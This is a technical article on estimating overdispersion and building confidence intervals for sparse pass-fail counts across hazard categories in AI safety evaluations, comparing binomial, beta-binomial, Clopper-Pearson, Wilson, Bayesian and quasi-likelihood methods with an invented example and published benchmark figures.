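# Estimating overdispersion and pooling sparse pass-fail counts across evaluation categories

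## Sparse pass-fail counts and what overdispersion means

Overdispersion means that a set of counts varies more than a simple probability model predicts. It can arise in AI safety evaluation because tests cover many categories, and failure rates usually differ between them. A category is a group of test prompts that share a topic or type of behaviour, such as one hazard. Evaluators collect the AI model's output for each prompt and mark it pass or fail, and each marked output is one graded response. A category's failure rate is the long-run share of its responses that would fail. Differences between these rates would be clear with hundreds of responses per category, but with five or ten they are hard to tell from chance. They still affect how much to trust the overall failure rate.

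The running example is an invented evaluation of one model, with 20 hazard categories, five distinct prompts in each, and one graded response per prompt.

| Failures out of 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of categories | 12 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

That makes 16 failures in 100 responses. Most categories have none, but that is weak evidence at this sample size. A category with a true failure rate of 10% would still show no failures in five responses 59% of the time.

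### One rate for every category

The simplest model gives all 20 categories the same failure rate $p$ and treats the responses as independent. The number of failures $Y$ among $n$ responses then follows the binomial distribution,

$$P(Y=y) = \binom{n}{y}\, p^{y} (1-p)^{n-y}.$$

A single response, scored 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, has variance $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of failure. Variances of independent responses add, so the number of failures in $n$ responses has mean $np$ and variance $np(1-p)$. The model has no separate parameter for the variance, which is fully determined by $n$ and $p$.

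For the invented table, $p$ is about 0.16, so the binomial variance is $5 \times 0.16 \times 0.84 = 0.67$. The counts have a mean of 0.8, and their squared distances from that mean sum to 33.2. Dividing by 19 (one less than the number of categories) gives a sample variance of 1.75, or 2.6 times the binomial variance.

The excess is also visible in the individual counts. At a common rate of 0.16, about 8.4 of the 20 categories should have no failures, but 12 have none. One category failed five times out of five, which should happen in only about one such table in 480. That category also contributes 17.6 of the 33.2, more than half, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact value of 1.75.

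### Letting the rate differ between categories

Suppose instead that each category has a rate of its own, and treat these rates as random draws with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Given its rate $p$, a category's count is binomial as before. The variance of a count now has two parts. One is the average binomial variance inside a category. Since the average of $p^2$ is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$, this part equals

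$$\mathrm{E}\big(np(1-p)\big) = n\mu(1-\mu) - n\sigma^2.$$

The other part is the variance of the category's expected count, $np$, which is $n^2\sigma^2$. Together they give

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = n\mu(1-\mu) + n(n-1)\sigma^2.$$

The first term is the binomial variance at the average rate. The second is the extra, and its multiplier $n(n-1)$ is the number of ordered pairs of responses in a category. Pairs come into it because two responses from one category share the same $p$, so that a failure in one makes a failure in the other more likely. Their covariance is exactly $\sigma^2$. Dividing by the variance of a single response turns this into a correlation, the intraclass correlation:

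$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu(1-\mu)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(Y) = n\mu(1-\mu)\,\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big).$$

$\rho$ is 0 when every category has the same rate, and 1 when every category either always fails or never fails. When $\rho$ is 1, a second response from a category adds no information to the first. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same structure for benchmark scores without choosing a distribution for the rates. The variance that allows for clusters of related questions equals the ordinary variance plus a sum of cross-products between different questions in the same cluster.

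The dispersion factor, $\phi$, is the ratio of the observed variance of the counts to the binomial variance. When every category has $n$ responses, $\phi$ corresponds to $1+(n-1)\rho$. In the invented table, $\phi = 2.6$ and $n = 5$, so $\rho = 1.6/4 = 0.40$. This estimate is rough because the observed variance, 1.75, comes from only 20 counts.

Because $\rho$ is multiplied by $n-1$, its effect depends on the sample size. With one response per category the factor is 1 for any $\rho$, so the counts cannot show that the rates differ. With large groups, even a tiny $\rho$ matters. Young-Xu and Chan (2008), in *Pooling overdispersed binomial data to estimate event rate*, combined 41 groups of patients taking an antifungal drug, averaging about 73 patients each, and counted those who stopped treatment because of side effects. The fitted $\rho$ was only about 0.027, but allowing for differences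 between groups raised the standard error of the overall rate from 0.34 to 0.59 percentage points. (Their printed formula for the variance of a count is wrong because it omits the factor $1+(n-1)\rho$.) At five responses per category, a $\rho$ of 0.027 would raise the variance by 11%, which is too little to detect in 20 categories, so overdispersion is detectable in sparse tables only when it is large.

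When categories differ in size, $\phi$ and $\rho$ lead to different models. *Prediction Intervals for Overdispersed Binomial Endpoints* (Menssen and Rathjens, 2025) compares the two for toxicology data such as tumour counts in past control groups of rats, where each group corresponds to a category here. The quasi-binomial approach multiplies the binomial variance of every group by the same $\phi$. If $\rho$ is constant instead, the multiplier increases with group size. When the groups are equal in size, as in the invented table, the multiplier is the same for every group in both models.

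### The beta-binomial model

The variance formula holds for any distribution of category rates. To calculate the probability of a particular table, however, an analyst has to choose a shape for that distribution, and the usual choice is the beta distribution. It covers the range from 0 to 1 with a density proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers. Its mean is $\mu = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The sum $\kappa = \alpha+\beta$ is the concentration, and the variance of the rates is $\mu(1-\mu)/(\kappa+1)$, so that

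$$\rho = \frac{1}{\alpha+\beta+1}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

A large $\kappa$ means the categories have nearly the same rate. The value of $\kappa$ is 99 at $\rho = 0.01$ and 1.5 at $\rho = 0.40$.

The beta-binomial model combines the two stages: each category's rate comes from a Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) distribution, and its count is binomial given that rate. Averaging over the unknown rate gives

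$$P(Y=y) = \binom{n}{y} \frac{B(\alpha+y,\; \beta+n-y)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta density integrate to 1. This formula is easy to compute, which is much of the reason for the model's popularity. The statistician J. G. Skellam defended the beta form in 1948 only as a convenient approximation that would serve in most cases, in a passage that Young-Xu and Chan quote, and nothing about language models makes it more than that.

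For a mean of 0.16 and a $\rho$ of 0.40, $\alpha$ is 0.24 and $\beta$ is 1.26. These values describe a very lopsided set of categories, with a little over a third of them failing less than 1% of the time and about one in nine failing more than half the time. The expected numbers of categories under the two models, next to the invented table, are:

| Failures out of 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
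| Invented table | 12 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One common rate, 0.16 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Beta-binomial, mean 0.16, $\rho$ = 0.40 | 12.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The beta-binomial row accounts for both the many zeros and the category with five failures. Some improvement over the common-rate row was bound to appear, because the beta-binomial has one more parameter, and that parameter was estimated from the same table. A good fit is also weak evidence for the beta shape in particular. *Beta‐binomial model for meta‐analysis of odds ratios* points out that any sum of $n$ pass-fail responses with the same average rate and the same $\rho$ has the same mean and variance, so the mechanisms that could produce such a sum differ only in finer features of the distribution.

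### Where the extra variation comes from

The algebra above works for any grouping of responses, so someone can compute a $\rho$ from grouped pass-fail data without knowing what the responses in a group have in common. This makes the result easy to misread, because in a safety evaluation there are at least three factors they might share.

One possibility is that the categories really differ. For example, the developer may have focused more on training the model to refuse requests about weapons than on medical advice. In this case, $\rho$ is the correlation between responses to two different prompts from the same category, and it describes the spread of category rates. This is the intended reading of the invented table, where all five prompts in a category are distinct.

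Prompts inside a category also differ in difficulty, but if the prompts are unrelated, this does not by itself inflate the spread of the counts. Suppose a category has a failure rate of 20%. Each prompt might fail one time in five, or a fifth of the prompts might always fail and the rest never fail. If the evaluator picks prompts at random from a large supply and grades one response to each, the counts have the same distribution in both cases, because each response fails with probability 0.2 independently of the others. The binomial variance already includes this variation in difficulty.

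Differences in difficulty between prompts within a category can even make the counts vary less than the binomial model predicts. If someone deliberately writes one very hard prompt and four easy ones for every category, most categories will show exactly one failure, and the estimate of $\rho$ will be negative. Menssen and Rathjens rule out a negative $\rho$ in their setting because it would mean that a tumour in one rat makes tumours in its companions less likely. That biological argument doesn't apply to a prompt set that someone has balanced by hand.

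The inflation comes back when the prompts are not distinct, because five rewordings of one request behave more like one prompt than like five. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) and gives all prompts in a cluster the same success rate. The relevant $\rho$ is then the correlation between responses to related prompts. If each category contains a single cluster of near-copies, a table by category will show high overdispersion, and readers cannot tell from the counts that it comes from the wording of a few requests rather than from the hazard.

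The third candidate is repetition of a single prompt. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so an evaluator can send the same prompt many times and grade every output. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) describes this with a two-stage model one level below the category. Each prompt has a success rate drawn from a distribution of difficulty, and each repeated output passes with that probability. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. These runs share both the prompt and the category, so in this two-level picture their correlation is at least as high as that between two different prompts from the category, and usually much higher.

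Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the correlation between runs of the same programming problem. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems under two prompt templates. The correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744 across the 14 systems they judged comparable. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Putting the median into the earlier factor gives $1 + 4 \times 0.744 = 3.98$, so five runs of one problem provide about as much evidence about the wider population as $5/3.98 = 1.26$ single runs of fresh problems. Further runs add little, because the equivalent number of fresh problems approaches a limit of $1/\rho$, or 1.34.

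These figures come from one coding benchmark at a low randomness setting (a temperature of 0.3), and Zhou and colleagues warn that the balance would shift at higher temperatures or with more problems of medium difficulty. Results for safety prompts may well differ. The limit of $1/\rho$ still applies whenever the runs of a prompt are independent given its rate, but $\rho$ has to be measured again for each new setting. Repeated grading of the same item also adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that, on a balanced sample from a public benchmark, ten ratings of an item by a language model carry as much information as one to two independent ratings.

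A design can mix repeated runs with distinct prompts. If a category's $n$ responses come from several unrelated prompts with $R$ runs each, every response has $R-1$ companions from its own prompt and $n-R$ from other prompts in the category, and the variance factor becomes

$$1 + (R-1)\,\rho_{\text{run}} + (n-R)\,\rho_{\text{category}}.$$

With $R = 1$ this is the formula for distinct prompts. If the evaluator behind the invented table had instead written one prompt per category and run it five times, the counts and the estimate of 0.40 could be exactly the same. But the category with five failures might then be dangerous overall, or safe except for one badly handled prompt, and no analysis of the table could tell which. Repeating a prompt helps estimate that prompt's own failure rate, but evidence about the rest of the category has to come from other prompts.

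### Sparse categories in published evaluations

Ten prompts per category is a common design. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of refusals, has ten prompts in each of 44 categories of unsafe request, and graded one response per prompt from each of 56 models. Its categories are equal in size because earlier test sets had concentrated on a few popular hazards and neglected others. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) uses all 440 SORRY-Bench prompts, along with 700 from another benchmark that covers 14 categories.

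A 2026 study makes it possible to look at actual counts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and recorded one response per prompt from each. The prompts fall into 14 hazard categories with between 10 and 25 prompts each, and seven of the categories have exactly ten. The authors removed near-duplicate prompts first, which guards against the problem of reworded requests. They were studying the manner in which models refuse, but they also report how often each model refused in each category, and with ten prompts the percentages translate directly into counts. If any full or partial compliance counts as a failure, the seven smallest categories look like this for two of the OpenAI models:

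| Category (10 prompts each) | GPT-4o | GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter abuse | 1 | 2 |
| Elections | 5 | 0 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 0 | 1 (of 9 graded) |
| Intellectual property | 1 | 0 |
| Non-violent crimes | 1 | 1 |
| Privacy | 0 | 2 |
| Specialized advice | 8 | 5 |

GPT-4o has 16 failures in 70 responses. The sample variance of its seven category counts is 9.2, compared with 1.8 expected under a binomial with a common failure rate, a ratio of about 5.2. GPT-5.3 has 11 failures in 69 responses and a ratio of about 2.2, close to that of the invented table. Both ratios are unreliable because each comes from only seven categories. The GPT-5.3 ratio is especially fragile because the apparent overdispersion comes entirely from one category, specialized advice. Without it, the other six counts vary slightly less than expected under a common failure rate. Specialized advice is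 also arguably a different kind of category, since many people would not consider answering a medical or legal question a failure.

Blocked requests and grading errors make such tables even less informative than they look. For some models, the provider's filters blocked some requests before the model could respond (19 of 200 each for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20), and Li and colleagues exclude these from the category rates. They used a language model to judge whether each response complied, and its labels matched the human labels in 95 of 100 test cases. That agreement is good, but in a category of ten prompts, one wrong grade changes the failure rate by ten percentage points.

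Analysts tend to handle a table like this in one of four ways. Some report each category separately, using only its own few responses. Others pool all the responses into one rate and widen its error bar to allow for overdispersion. A third group fits a distribution of category rates, typically by maximum likelihood in the beta-binomial model, and uses it to pull each category's estimate towards the overall rate, which is called shrinkage. A fourth group puts a prior on the spread between categories, so that outside knowledge can supplement the sparse counts. Much of the disagreement is about whether a handful of responses per category can determine $\rho$, whether the categories are exchangeable, and which failure rate the result should describe. Categories are exchangeable if, before seeing the data, swapping their labels would not change anyone's expectations. The result could describe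 the failure rate over these 20 categories, the rate in an untested category, or the rate users will meet in practice.

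## Reporting each category on its own

Reporting categories separately treats the table as 20 small evaluations, and nobody has to assume anything about how the categories relate.

The main argument for reporting each category separately is that an average can hide the category that matters most. In the invented table, 5 of the 16 failures come from one category that failed every time. A developer could bring the overall rate down from 16% to 5% by fixing every category except this one. If the category were about biological weapons, 5% would be a very misleading summary. Shrinkage has a milder version of the same problem, because it would use results from other categories to lower this category's estimate from 100%.

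Published averages hide such differences. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) gives an average safety score of 73.2% across ten domains, but the scores have a standard deviation of 26 points, and 12 of the 20 models scored 100% in at least one domain. The category with the lowest failure rate can also have the highest rate of severe failures, but an average over categories counts mild and severe failures equally. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark with seven top-level risk categories, illegal activities had the lowest average rate of unsafe responses to adversarial prompts (18.27%) but the highest rate of violations that the benchmark classes as highly actionable (13.28%).

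There is also a statistical argument for separate reporting. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out that responses from different sub-tasks of a benchmark are not draws from one distribution, so the size of the whole benchmark can't justify large-sample formulas. They conclude that analysts should treat each sub-task separately. Their argument doesn't rule out models in which the rates differ, and they use one in a later experiment on clustered questions.

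### Intervals for a single proportion

A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated evaluations. The share it really captures is its coverage. The textbook method relies on a normal approximation. With $\hat p = y/n$ for the observed proportion, it gives

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

At 0 failures out of 5, the formula estimates the variance from an observed rate of zero, so the square root is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. Five passes then look like proof that the category never fails. The interval also has zero width at 5 failures out of 5. Bowyer and colleagues state that one end of the interval falls outside the range from 0 to 1 whenever $\hat p$ or $1-\hat p$ is below $1/(1+n/1.96^2)$. With $n = 5$ that threshold is 0.43, so this happens at 1, 2, 3 and 4 failures, and none of the six possible counts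 gives a usable interval.

The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the approximation by using the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the rate at which the observed count or a lower one would have probability 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one would have probability 2.5%. For no failures in five, the upper limit solves $(1-p)^5 = 0.025$, which gives $p = 0.52$, and the lower limit is 0.

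The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but computes the variance at each candidate rate $p$ instead of at $\hat p$. It contains every $p$ that satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}.$$

With $\hat p = 0$ this reduces to $p \le 3.84/(n+3.84)$, or 0.43 for five responses.

The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing the analyst's beliefs about the rate before seeing the data. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After $y$ failures in $n$ responses, the updated distribution (the posterior) is Beta($1+y$, $1+n-y$), and the interval is its central 95%. Unlike a confidence interval, this interval has a 95% probability of containing the rate, given the prior and the data.

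For the counts in the invented table, the four methods give:

| Failures out of 5 | Categories | Normal approximation | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.52 | 0 to 0.43 | 0.004 to 0.46 |
| 1 | 4 | −0.15 to 0.55 | 0.005 to 0.72 | 0.04 to 0.62 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.03 to 0.83 | 0.05 to 0.85 | 0.12 to 0.77 | 0.12 to 0.78 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.17 to 1.03 | 0.15 to 0.95 | 0.23 to 0.88 | 0.22 to 0.88 |
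| 5 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.48 to 1 | 0.57 to 1 | 0.54 to 0.996 |

Statisticians disagree about which of the last three to prefer. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative". For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend either Wilson or a Bayesian interval with a slightly different prior, Beta(½, ½). *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) treats the extra width of Clopper-Pearson as a minor drawback. Clopper-Pearson is conservative at five responses. If the true rate is 16%, its 95% interval contains that rate 99.7% of the time.

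For safety categories, the conservative choice, Clopper-Pearson, still seems better, because Wilson does worst near 0 and 1. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which recommends Wilson for tests of computer-using agents, overstates its coverage by describing it as near the nominal level even with three runs and extreme success rates. With five responses and a true failure rate just under 3.6%, Wilson's coverage is only 83%, because a single failure moves the whole interval above the true rate. Those misses make the category look worse than it is, but misses that make it look better are more worrying. A category that fails slightly more than 43% of the time has a 5.8% chance of passing all five prompts and getting a Wilson upper limit below its true rate. Clopper-Pearson keeps the chance of that kind of error to at most 2.5% whatever the true rate is.

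When there are zero failures, the uniform-prior interval has a lower limit of 0.004. If a category's true rate is 0.1%, no possible count gives an interval that contains it, so the coverage is zero. Brown and colleagues fix the same defect in their preferred Bayesian interval by setting the lower limit to 0 when the count is 0, and the fix works here as well. For analysts who already believe the rate is close to 0, *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) describes modified Clopper-Pearson intervals that are shorter and more accurate than Wilson in that region but may have bad coverage elsewhere. Choosing them brings in outside beliefs about the rates, which many people who report categories separately want to avoid.

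All of these intervals assume that the responses within a category are independent. If a category with no failures consists of five rewordings of one request, its upper limit could be close to 0.975, the Clopper-Pearson limit for 0 out of 1. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a real example where it is unclear whether to count prompts or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts, which gives an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per response.

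The intervals also don't account for grading errors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against running statistics on a language model's uncorrected grades and provides a correction that uses a sample of human labels. The correction requires at least 15 human labels and 50 items, so it can't be used for a category of five items.

### How the intervals perform in simulation

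Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated benchmarks, where they knew the true rate. They drew 100 success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. Each question passed or failed independently at its dataset's true rate. They computed intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and measured coverage, which is how often each method's intervals contained the true rate. Repeating the simulation with five random seeds changed the coverage by only about 0.001.

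The normal approximation fell short of its stated level at every size. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it about one and a half times as often as they should. Coverage is much lower with fewer questions because the intervals have zero width when a dataset is all passes or all failures. The design uses uniform true rates, which makes every count from 0 to $n$ equally likely. Half of all three-question datasets are therefore all passes or all failures, so coverage can't exceed 50% at that size. The limit at ten questions is 82%. For five responses, as in the invented table, the exact average coverage is 64%.

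The bootstrap, which resamples the observed responses many times and uses the spread of the results, also did badly. If all five responses pass, every resample contains five passes, so the bootstrap interval also has zero width. Arawjo's simulations gave similar results, and he strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. In Bowyer and colleagues' experiment, coverage of the Wilson and uniform-prior intervals stayed close to the stated level at all four sample sizes, while the Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

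The Bayesian interval did well partly because the simulation drew its true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as a prior. Bowyer and colleagues checked this by drawing the rates from narrower distributions centred near 0.17, 0.5 and 0.83. The Bayesian intervals became too wide, which is safer than being too narrow, and the excess width shrank with more data. None of these distributions resembles a safety table in which most categories almost never fail and a few fail often, so the experiment is better evidence against the normal approximation than for any one replacement.

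When failures are rare, a larger sample doesn't reliably make the normal approximation more accurate. Brown and colleagues calculate that, at a true rate of 0.5%, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval climbs to 94.5% at 591 responses and then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because, from 592 responses onwards, the interval from a dataset with exactly one failure ends below the true rate.

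### Twenty intervals at once

If a table had 20 independent intervals, each with exactly 95% coverage, at least one would miss its true rate 64% of the time. For Clopper-Pearson intervals based on five responses each, the figure is at most 40%, because each interval misses no more than 2.5% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of intervals, so each of the 20 becomes a 99.75% interval. The upper limit for 0 out of 5 then solves $(1-p)^5 = 0.00125$ and rises from 0.52 to 0.74. For 5 out of 5, the lower limit falls from 0.48 to 0.26. Arawjo prefers the Šidák correction, which is exact for independent intervals, and warns that Bonferroni is too conservative when comparisons share test items. Here the categories share no prompts, and the Šidák upper limit for 0 out of 5 is also 0.74.

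Someone responsible for one category, chosen before seeing the results, can use the uncorrected interval, but anyone who scans the table for the worst category or wants all 20 intervals to contain their true rates at once needs the correction. The category with five failures still stands out after correction, since its lower limit of 26% is well above the overall rate of 16%.

Checking whether two categories' intervals overlap doesn't work as a way to compare them. The uncorrected Clopper-Pearson intervals for 0 out of 5 and 5 out of 5 overlap slightly, between 0.48 and 0.52, even though these are the most different results possible with five trials each. Fisher's exact test, which compares the two counts directly, gives a p-value of 0.008 if the analyst picked this pair of categories in advance.

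### The cost of precision

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a category fails less than 5% of the time. The natural tool is a one-sided 95% upper limit, since only high rates are a concern. After $n$ responses without a failure, the limit is below 5% when

$$0.95^n < 0.05, \qquad n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4.$$

So the evaluator needs 59 clean responses per category, or 1,180 for all 20, compared with 100 in the invented table. The "rule of three" approximates the upper limit after $n$ clean responses as $3/n$. For a 1% target, Kaur gives 299 responses, which would be 5,980 for 20 categories.

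Even these numbers are optimistic, because they apply only if no failures occur. A category with a true rate of 1%, well under the target, has only a 55% chance of producing no failures in 59 responses. After one failure, the evaluator needs 93 responses in total to bring the limit below 5%. An even chance of no failures in any of the 20 categories would require true rates of around 0.06%.

The 59 responses per category are enough for the joint claim that all 20 failure rates are below 5%, because making that claim wrongly would require every category with a rate of 5% or higher to show no failures. Clearing categories one at a time is riskier because of multiple testing. If all 20 failed 5% of the time, about one of them would show no failures by luck and be wrongly cleared. Holding the chance of any such mistake to 5% takes 117 responses without a failure per category, or 2,340 overall.

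### Whether such wide intervals are useful

An interval from 0 to 0.52 rarely helps anyone make a decision, because it is compatible with both a category that almost never fails and one that fails half the time. Doubling the sample to ten prompts only lowers the upper limit to 0.31. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) sorts 100 harmful requests into seven categories and warns that two of them are too small for strong conclusions. One of the two, with four requests, covers chemical and biological weapons and drugs, which is probably where readers would most want an answer. Arawjo's software goes further and reports no statistics below 15 items, which would leave every category in the invented table blank. He describes this cutoff as only loosely informed by his simulations.

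Defenders of separate reporting reply that the wide interval accurately reflects how little five responses reveal, and that any extra precision would have to come from an assumption. *PresenceBench* (2026) takes a similar approach to its safety results. One version of its system had 6 failures in 72 cases and the baseline had 1, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.116 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.579 after). The paper gives the counts and intervals and treats the difference as a hypothesis for later work. Kaur likewise wants developers to publish an exact upper limit for every harm category, arguing that they already have the data to calculate it.

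I think the reply is right about honesty, but it only partly answers the objection.

Five responses can show that a category's failure rate is too high, but not that it is acceptably low. With 5% as the acceptable failure rate, the four categories with two or more failures have Clopper-Pearson lower limits above 5%, and two of those limits stay above it after the Bonferroni correction. None of the other 16 categories can be shown to be below 5%, because even a perfect score leaves a one-sided upper limit of 45%. Kaur's way of weighing a clean result, which compares its probability under a high failure rate and under an acceptable one, leads to the same conclusion. Five passes cut the odds of a 50% failure rate against a 5% rate by a factor of 25, but the odds of 10% against 5% by a factor of only 1.3.

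Separate intervals are also wide because each one uses only its own category's results. An upper limit of 0.52 is reasonable for any one clean category taken alone, but most of the table's 12 clean categories must have failure rates far below it. If all 20 categories failed 52% of the time, only about one in 40 would pass all five prompts. To use this evidence to narrow the intervals, an analyst has to assume something about how the categories relate.

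## Pooling the counts and widening the error bar

The mildest assumption that lets categories share evidence is that they come from one population of categories with some average failure rate. Pooling estimates that average and nothing else. For the invented table the estimate is 16 failures in 100 responses, or 16%, just as if all 20 categories had the same rate. The difference is in the uncertainty, which comes from the observed spread of the counts instead of the binomial formula. (Someone who cares only about these 20 categories, and not the wider population, needs a smaller error bar.)

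The main advantage of this method is that it uses only the mean and variance of the counts, so the analyst doesn't have to assume that category rates follow a beta distribution or any other particular shape. Anyone with the published table can also redo the calculation in a few minutes, which is useful when a developer reports on its own model.

### Two ways to estimate the spread

Pearson's statistic measures how far each count lies from what a common rate would predict, relative to the binomial variance. For $m$ categories with $n$ responses each,

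$$X^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{(y_i - n\hat p)^2}{n\hat p(1-\hat p)}.$$

In the invented table, the expected count is 0.8 and the binomial variance is 0.672. A category with no failures contributes $0.64/0.672 = 0.95$, so the 12 such categories add 11.4. The four categories with one failure add 0.2 in total, the two with two failures add 4.3, the one with three adds 7.2, and the one with five adds 26.3. The total is 49.4.

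If all categories had the same rate, the total would average about $m-1 = 19$. (It is 19 and not 20 because $\hat p$ comes from the same counts.) The estimate of the dispersion factor is therefore

$$\hat\phi = \frac{49.4}{19} = 2.60, \qquad \hat\rho = \frac{\hat\phi - 1}{n-1} = \frac{1.60}{4} = 0.40.$$

This is the same calculation as dividing the sample variance by the binomial variance, arranged so that it also works for categories of different sizes.

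The analysis-of-variance estimator starts from the individual responses, scored 0 or 1, and compares variation between categories with variation inside them. The between-category mean square is

$$\mathrm{MSB} = \frac{n\sum_i (\hat p_i - \hat p)^2}{m-1} = \frac{6.64}{19} = 0.349,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the observed proportion in category $i$. The within-category mean square is

$$\mathrm{MSW} = \frac{\sum_i n\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{m(n-1)} = \frac{6.8}{80} = 0.085.$$

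Only the seven categories with mixed results contribute to the 6.8, because there is no variation inside a category that passed or failed every time. On average, MSW equals the variance of a response inside its category, and MSB equals that variance plus $n\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the category rates. Subtracting gives $\hat\sigma^2 = (0.349-0.085)/5 = 0.053$, and

$$\hat\rho = \frac{0.053}{0.053+0.085} = 0.38.$$

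The estimates 0.40 and 0.38 differ because Pearson's method uses $\hat p(1-\hat p) = 0.1344$ as the variance of a single response. This value is slightly too low on average because $\hat p$ is itself an estimate. The analysis of variance gives 0.1379, which is higher by exactly the estimated variance of $\hat p$, 0.0035. The gap between 0.40 and 0.38 hardly matters here, since the uncertainty about $\rho$ from 20 sparse counts is far larger.

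An error bar on $\rho$ itself requires more assumptions. D. F. Moore worked out the large-sample uncertainty of moment estimates in 1986, and Doebler's *bbm* provides an R function for it. The uncertainty of a variance depends on the skewness and kurtosis of the counts (how lopsided and how heavy-tailed they are). By default, the function calculates these from the beta-binomial formulas instead of the data. The error bar on $\rho$ then assumes a beta-binomial distribution, even if the analyst chose moments to avoid assuming one. The error bar on the overall rate doesn't need this assumption.

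### From the dispersion factor to an error bar

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameter values under which the observed counts are most probable, so it needs a full probability model. Robert Wedderburn showed in 1974 that an analyst can get by with less. His quasi-likelihood method requires only a statement of how the variance depends on the mean, such as

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_i) = \phi\, n_i\,\mu(1-\mu),$$

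where $n_i$ is the number of responses in category $i$. The estimate of the overall rate $\mu$ then solves

$$\sum_i \frac{y_i - n_i\mu}{\phi\,\mu(1-\mu)} = 0.$$

The factor $\phi$ cancels, so the solution is total failures divided by total responses, whatever the overdispersion. Only the standard error changes. With $N$ responses in total it becomes

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\hat\phi}\,\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}} = 1.61 \times 0.037 = 0.059.$$

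Without the correction, the 95% interval for the overall rate would run from 9% to 23%. If $\phi$ really is 2.6, an interval that narrow contains the true rate only about 78% of the time. The corrected interval runs from 4% to 28%. Its multiplier is 2.09, from the t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, instead of 1.96, because the spread is estimated from 20 counts.

The correction is equivalent to treating the 100 responses as $100/2.6 \approx 38$ independent ones. Using this effective sample size in the Wilson formula gives an interval from 8% to 31%. Its upper end is higher because Wilson doesn't force the interval to be symmetric around a small observed rate, and that is probably the better direction to err in a safety report.

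The calculation breaks down when there are no failures, because every term in Pearson's statistic is zero divided by zero and the standard error is zero. An effective sample size would still give a sensible upper limit, but the analyst would have to take $\phi$ from a source other than the table.

### Categories of unequal size

With equal categories, every sensible weighting gives the same overall rate. With unequal ones, the choice between a constant $\phi$ and a constant $\rho$ starts to matter. A constant $\phi$ gives each response equal weight, so a category with 50 responses counts ten times as much as one with five. If $\rho$ is constant, this is wasteful, because most of the 50 responses repeat what the others already revealed about that category. The most precise weighted average uses weights inversely proportional to the variance of each category's proportion:

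$$w_i = \frac{n_i}{1+\rho(n_i-1)}.$$

At $\rho = 0$ a category's weight is its number of responses, and at $\rho = 1$ every category has a weight of 1. At $\rho = 0.40$ a category with five responses has a weight of 1.92, one with 50 has a weight of 2.43, and no category can have a weight above $1/\rho = 2.5$.

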